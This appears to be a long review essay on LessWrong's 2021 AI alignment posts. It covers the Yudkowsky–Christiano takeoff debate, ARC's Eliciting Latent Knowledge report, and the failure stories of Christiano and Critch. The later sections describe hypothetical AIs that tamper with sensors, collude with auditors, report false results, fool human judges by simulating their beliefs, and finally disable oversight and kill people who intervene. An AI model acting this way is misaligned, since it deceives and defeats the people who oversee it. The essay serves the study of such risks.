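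Ben Pace of the LessWrong team reviewed this log, and Arnold would have paid him $50 for the review if staff had been eligible. Pace valued seeing how Christiano's essay looks to somebody who has thought equally hard and reached a different view. He admitted that Yudkowsky sounds exasperated and a little desperate, but thought that anyone other than Christiano should get over that and read the log. The chimpanzee argument left Pace at least fairly scared of a similar jump in AI.

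### Forecasting from biology

In his essay on timelines, a dialogue with fictional speakers, Yudkowsky argued that the method behind forecasts such as Cotra's, which rest partly on comparisons with the brain and evolution, gives no useful information. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Yudkowsky expected it sooner. Karnofsky replied that Cotra's report was meant as a soft upper bound and didn't assume developers would stick with current techniques.

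The reviewer Adam Shimi found the essay frustrating and needlessly insulting, but right on its key points. He listed the mistakes it exposes, including piling one arbitrary assumption on another and comparing the speed of evolution with that of engineering without considering how differently the two search for designs. Arnold had struggled to extract these points from the essay himself, so he awarded Shimi $100.

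Cotra's report has fared better than Shimi's criticism suggested. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting the AI boom and finds that most of the assumptions its critics challenged have held up. Yudkowsky was right that the report's forecast date, in the 2050s, was too late, but he seems to have been too harsh about the method.

### The disputes in 2025 and 2026

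In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky's forecast had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano's had. On this evidence alone, a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is a modest shift. Neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem. Christiano had guessed that if an AI won gold, it had only a 20% chance of solving all six.

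The result is also weak evidence about the economy, since Christiano had said a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact. His own test is still unresolved. World output is growing by a few percent a year, far below 19%, and Yudkowsky could win on this measure only when it was too late to collect on a bet. Meanwhile, AI has become a large business with a huge number of users, without a sudden leap to superintelligence. This looks more like the run-up Christiano described, though Yudkowsky said his view was compatible with it.

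The argument from GPT about agency has aged badly, because developers have since turned language models into agents, much as the commenter's reservation about economic pressure implied. Ngo's position has held up better, since understanding did run ahead of agency for a while. Language models contained a great deal of knowledge about the world for several years before they could carry out long tasks unaided. But that gap is closing because people want models to do such tasks, which favours Yudkowsky's side. Today's agents are at best indirect evidence about his central claim, which concerns systems strong enough for a pivotal act.

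Yudkowsky has not softened his views. In 2025 he and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the reader's review *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, they hold that alignment is far beyond present abilities, that nobody can safely experiment on an AI close to superintelligence, and that lessons from weaker systems won't help much. The last point connects the two disputes. If progress is gradual and early systems resemble later ones, researchers can learn from their mistakes, which is much of why Christiano and Ngo are more optimistic. It is less clear how far either of them has changed his mind since 2021.

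Critics of the book have repeated some of the complaints reviewers made about the logs. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but less coherent, and thought it didn't fully explain its premises. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read.

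## How Eliciting Latent Knowledge and the failure stories fared

Yudkowsky and Soares argued that alignment was far beyond anyone's present abilities, but Christiano's research group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), hoped to solve part of it. In December 2021, ARC published a technical report on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. The report came 4th, the highest rank of any AI post, and won $600. Two stories of how AI could end in catastrophe came 18th and 20th and won $400 each. Christiano wrote one of them, which describes much the same problem as ELK on the scale of a whole society.

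### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches for the actions that score best.

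Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the footage would look just as good as if the diamond were safe. The owner could install more cameras, but would then have to keep the security system from finding ways to fool those too.

The predictor must represent the tampering in its calculations, because otherwise it couldn't forecast what the camera would show afterwards. So the owner could add a "reporter", a second output that draws on the same calculations and answers questions in words. People would train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as footage of a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious, and hope it also answers honestly in harder cases.

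To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues treat the predictor and the person as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The person's network might have one for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Training could produce either of two reporters:

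- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It looks up where the diamond is and gives that answer.
- The **human simulator** takes the predicted footage and works out what a person would believe after watching it.

In the training cases, people can tell what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If the people make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. Otherwise, the reporters' answers differ only when the AI does something that people can't detect, which is when the owner most needs the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a comic example. An AI that has learned to say what people believe will answer "yes" when asked if it is honest. When the same person asks for a superintelligent insight, it will blame all problems on that person's outgroup.

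### Proposing a strategy and breaking it

ARC's method is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a case in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. If the builder can't show that the case is implausible, the proposal fails and the builder tries again. The case doesn't have to be likely, but the reporter's answer must be plainly wrong, and the AI must understand the question and know that the answer is wrong.

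Christiano and colleagues start by looking for better training data. Suppose one person operates the vault and tries to fool an observer. The software has a hundred flaws. The observer thinks of only three, and the operator exploits a different one, so the observer sees nothing wrong. If the operator labels the footage, a reporter that imitates the observer will get this case wrong. Training might instead produce a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would do as well as the direct translator in training, but would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows.

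The builder might then use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and do this as well as they can. Even so, the training that produced the predictor may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything resembling science. They say an AI that can explain why a protein folds as it does could take much more computing power to train than one that only predicts how it folds. ARC wants a solution that takes only slightly more computing power than training an ordinary AI, so within that limit the predictor might have learned things that nobody can explain to the owner.

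A more speculative idea is to search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. But the most predictive picture may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so someone who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there. ARC calls matching an AI's concepts to human ones "ontology identification" and considers it a crucial part of ELK.

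The builder can also keep the same data and change the training to favour the direct translator, for example by penalising complicated reporters. Translating a few variables seems simpler than simulating a person, but this works only while the predictor is fairly small. The human simulator's complexity depends on how people think, whereas the direct translator may become more complicated as the predictor grows, with no obvious limit.

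None of the strategies passed the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s test, but Christiano and colleagues expected to have made significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. In January and February 2022, ARC ran a contest for proposals and received 197. It awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

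### What the reviewers made of ELK

One of the entrants was Akash, who had just moved to Berkeley, California, and was new to AI safety. Akash's review, which Arnold reprinted in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, mainly describes how ELK affected people there. For two months ELK was one of the main topics of conversation. Junior researchers went on weekend retreats about it and discussed their training strategies over lunch, and for many it was their first chance to find out whether theoretical work suited them. Akash guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. A friend Akash invited to Berkeley to work on ELK later became a research resident at the AI company Anthropic.

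Akash also thought ELK might have made people's thinking less independent, and the report left Akash confused about where the problem fitted in. They wondered whether solving ELK would solve alignment as a whole, how anyone would safely get such a powerful predictor in the first place, and who would align the reporter if it also had to be superintelligent. Christiano later answered some of these questions, but Akash would have liked the answers in the report, which read like a paper with no introduction or discussion.

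Akash's most substantial objection was to the focus on the worst case. Akash thought it more natural to ask how much each proposal would improve the odds of getting an honest reporter than to discard it after one counterexample, and asked what ARC would do if powerful AI were two years away and every proposal still had a flaw.

Christiano and colleagues had given two reasons for their approach. A method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, too late for anyone to develop another, and testing ideas on simple imaginary cases is quicker than waiting for experiments. These are good reasons for choosing problems this way, but they don't help much with deciding what to use in an emergency, so Akash's complaint seems fair.

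Vaniver, another reviewer, considered the report one of the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community. Vaniver thought many readers didn't realise how old the problem was, but gave the three authors full credit for presenting it extremely well. They had connected toy examples with philosophical problems and got a lot of people to think about the same thing at the same time.

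A third reviewer wrote mainly to keep the post from dropping out of the vote for lack of a review. The reviewer praised the report as a model of how to present a concrete problem, but had given up after a few pages because it took so much effort to read.

In the same thread, someone recommended reading Christiano's "My research methodology" instead. That post came 27th in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, the last on the list to win $400. LessWrong's topic page *Research Taste* dates it to March 2021, nine months before the ELK report, and lists a single review. The same person wrote that review, calling the post their favourite of Christiano's and saying they wanted it to be mandatory reading before the report. They felt it explained how Christiano had arrived at the problem, while the report used ten times the space on one idea and said less about the larger danger. *How to do theoretical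 research, a personal perspective* finds the same basic research loop in both the post and the report, but not enough detail about how to carry out each step.

These reviews are good evidence that ELK influenced people, but much weaker evidence about whether its arguments are right, because none of them examines the counterexamples (Vaniver had written about the technical side elsewhere). This is roughly what Shah had expected of LessWrong's reviewers.

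### Whether anyone has solved it

About a year after the report came out, Vaniver wrote that ELK was still an open problem as far as they knew. Vaniver saw some value in the lack of a solution, because it gave people a more realistic idea of how fast the field moves. MIRI had apparently been sceptical from the start that a worst-case solution was possible. One commenter contrasted ELK with MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project, which aimed to make the problem easier by encouraging AIs to think more like people.

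Some later experiments involved an easier task. In "Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models" (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it, then tried to extract it. Because they planted the secret themselves, they could tell whether a method had found it. ARC's problem also covers knowledge that no person has, where nobody can check the answer this way. Success with planted secrets would be useful, but it wouldn't solve the worst case.

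### A society that trusts its sensors

The "outer" in Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) refers to whether developers are training an AI towards the right goal, as opposed to whether it learns the goal they chose. In the story, AIs take over more and more of the economy, running factories, choosing investments and designing weapons. Soon people can't tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge by results, which look good: products sell, their bank balances rise, and cities survive in war games.

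In the early failures, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In one war game, the drones can corrupt the communications and make everything look fine, so they let the enemy take a city. People fix these problems by adding more checks, such as penalising any AI whose good results later turn out to be false, auditing the auditors, and backing up each camera with a hundred others.

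This works for a long time, but eventually AIs design and build the sensors too. Whistleblowers don't help, because an AI trained to find alarming stories will always find one, and people can't tell which are real. A country can't pull out by itself without falling hopelessly behind its military rivals. In the end the machines disable or fool the sensors all at once and replace their data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

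This is the diamond problem with a civilisation instead of a vault. People trained the AIs to make sure nothing ever looks wrong, and the AIs do that. Each new sensor makes cheating harder but doesn't change their goal, so the failure comes later and is more complete.

In Christiano's story, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put the story at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these and didn't offer it as his main prediction. He thought a less competent society might collapse much earlier, with AIs committing fraud everywhere and people yelling at each other. He also expected some people at MIRI to find the story very implausible, because they thought AIs would probably develop goals of their own and turn on people sooner.

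Arnold's suspicion that the story was under-argued has some basis, since Christiano does little to show that events would go this way. But the story makes a good case against one tempting answer to ELK, which is to keep adding cameras.

### Companies that nobody steers

Christiano had written his story a few months earlier and decided to post it after reading a similar one. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, no single person, company or AI causes the disaster. Critch calls a process a RAAP if it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. The people at the front can swap places with those at the back, and the group will still arrive.

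In his main story, companies adopt software that can do a manager's job. Those that automate more make deals faster, so the rest have to follow. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other in materials, construction, electricity and robots, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages, which makes it hard to persuade a court that the companies are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies and can't stop them. The companies keep producing and gradually use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

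Critch then changes the details. In one version software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate instead of being left behind. Countries that regulate strictly lose business to those that don't. Each version ends the same way, because competition rewards whoever produces faster and pushes out whoever is slower, including people. In the fastest version, automated organisations trade in a digital currency and begin covering the Earth with factories in the second year. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out.

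He also tells a story in which two countries build systems to detect an attack and promise to retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions and everybody dies. It makes little difference whether a machine or a misinformed official gives the order. More reliable detectors would help, but so would removing the mutual threats.

Critch acknowledged that parts of this were not new. Scott Alexander had written in 2016 about an "ascended economy" of companies that run without people, and others had described AI companies racing to lower their safety standards. Critch complained that researchers working on the technical side of AI risk paid too little attention to such processes. He wanted more of them to study how groups of AIs interact and how to make these interactions less competitive.

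Adam Shimi, who had found Yudkowsky's timelines essay frustrating, called Critch's post one of the most important ever written on AI timelines and doom scenarios. He found some of its assumptions unconvincing, as he did with most such scenarios. But he was impressed that it showed a catastrophe doesn't require one AI to take over the world, a point he thought LessWrong readers were particularly likely to miss. The researcher Eric Drexler had made the same point in an earlier report, which Shimi considered completely unreadable. Shimi had required everyone he mentored in alignment to study Critch's post.

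### Misalignment or competition

Christiano didn't see how the production web could happen if the AIs were aligned with their owners. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade and produce as efficiently as it could, but at some point it would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who would presumably want to survive. If oxygen were running out, an aligned AI would warn the board and put as much effort into securing oxygen as into building factories. Vanessa Kosoy agreed, and saw the story as an ordinary case of AIs that don't do what their users want.

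Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that small shortfalls compound when a process repeats many times. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly checks its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to hold fewer of them, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Each board wants the other boards to stop doing this, but they fail to agree. Critch therefore attributed the failure to the bargaining between companies.

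Christiano sees an AI that keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting from what they really want as a central example of misalignment. One commenter concluded that the difference between the two stories was just a matter of wording, since Critch's AIs also deceive people and act against their wishes.

Some of the dispute is about words, but it also affects what researchers should work on. Critch believed that large companies would work hard on making AIs obey them anyway, so an additional researcher could do more good by studying how companies and countries can bargain with and govern each other. Christiano answered that very few people were working on alignment at the time, that a field can't grow quickly when a crisis comes, and that commercial incentives might not be enough, because companies could be satisfied with AIs that only appeared to do a good job.

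Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much of a competitive disadvantage restraint would be. Christiano thought that keeping people alive and respecting their values would cost an advanced economy very little. Critch agreed about the long run, but thought that companies with no aim except growth could win early on, before anyone had agreed to restrain them.

Carl Shulman backed Christiano, arguing that major governments would have the power and the motive to force a slowdown if their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them of the risk of human extinction. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about two fifths of the world's output, and the AI industry was even more concentrated. These governments already regulate companies and fight wars over much smaller matters. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually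 give up control of their technology this century until it caused human extinction, compared with at most about 3% for a world takeover by a single AI or group.

Another commenter tried to show that aligned AIs could still destroy the world. In the commenter's scenario, two governments overestimate how well their AIs understand military strategy, and the AIs sincerely advise them to make threats that lead to a war. Shulman replied that an AI capable enough to be given so much authority should be able to forecast such a risk. The commenter wasn't sure that leaders would notice if an AI lacked that ability.

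Christiano's argument about the ending of Critch's story seems stronger, since it is hard to call an AI aligned if it uses up its owners' oxygen. But Critch explains more convincingly how people might reach that ending. In his story, boards give up control one decision at a time, and each decision makes sense given what their competitors are doing. Christiano's story also depends on competitive pressure, because no country dares to stop alone. Better alignment would remove much of the danger in both stories, but competition could lead companies to use AIs before they were aligned well enough.

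In the prominent 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment", Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues take up Critch's side of the argument. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work and participation. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens, and humanity could permanently lose its influence without any coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power. So far, events look closest to the version of Critch's stories in which software replaces engineers first, since AI has spread through programming much faster than through company management.
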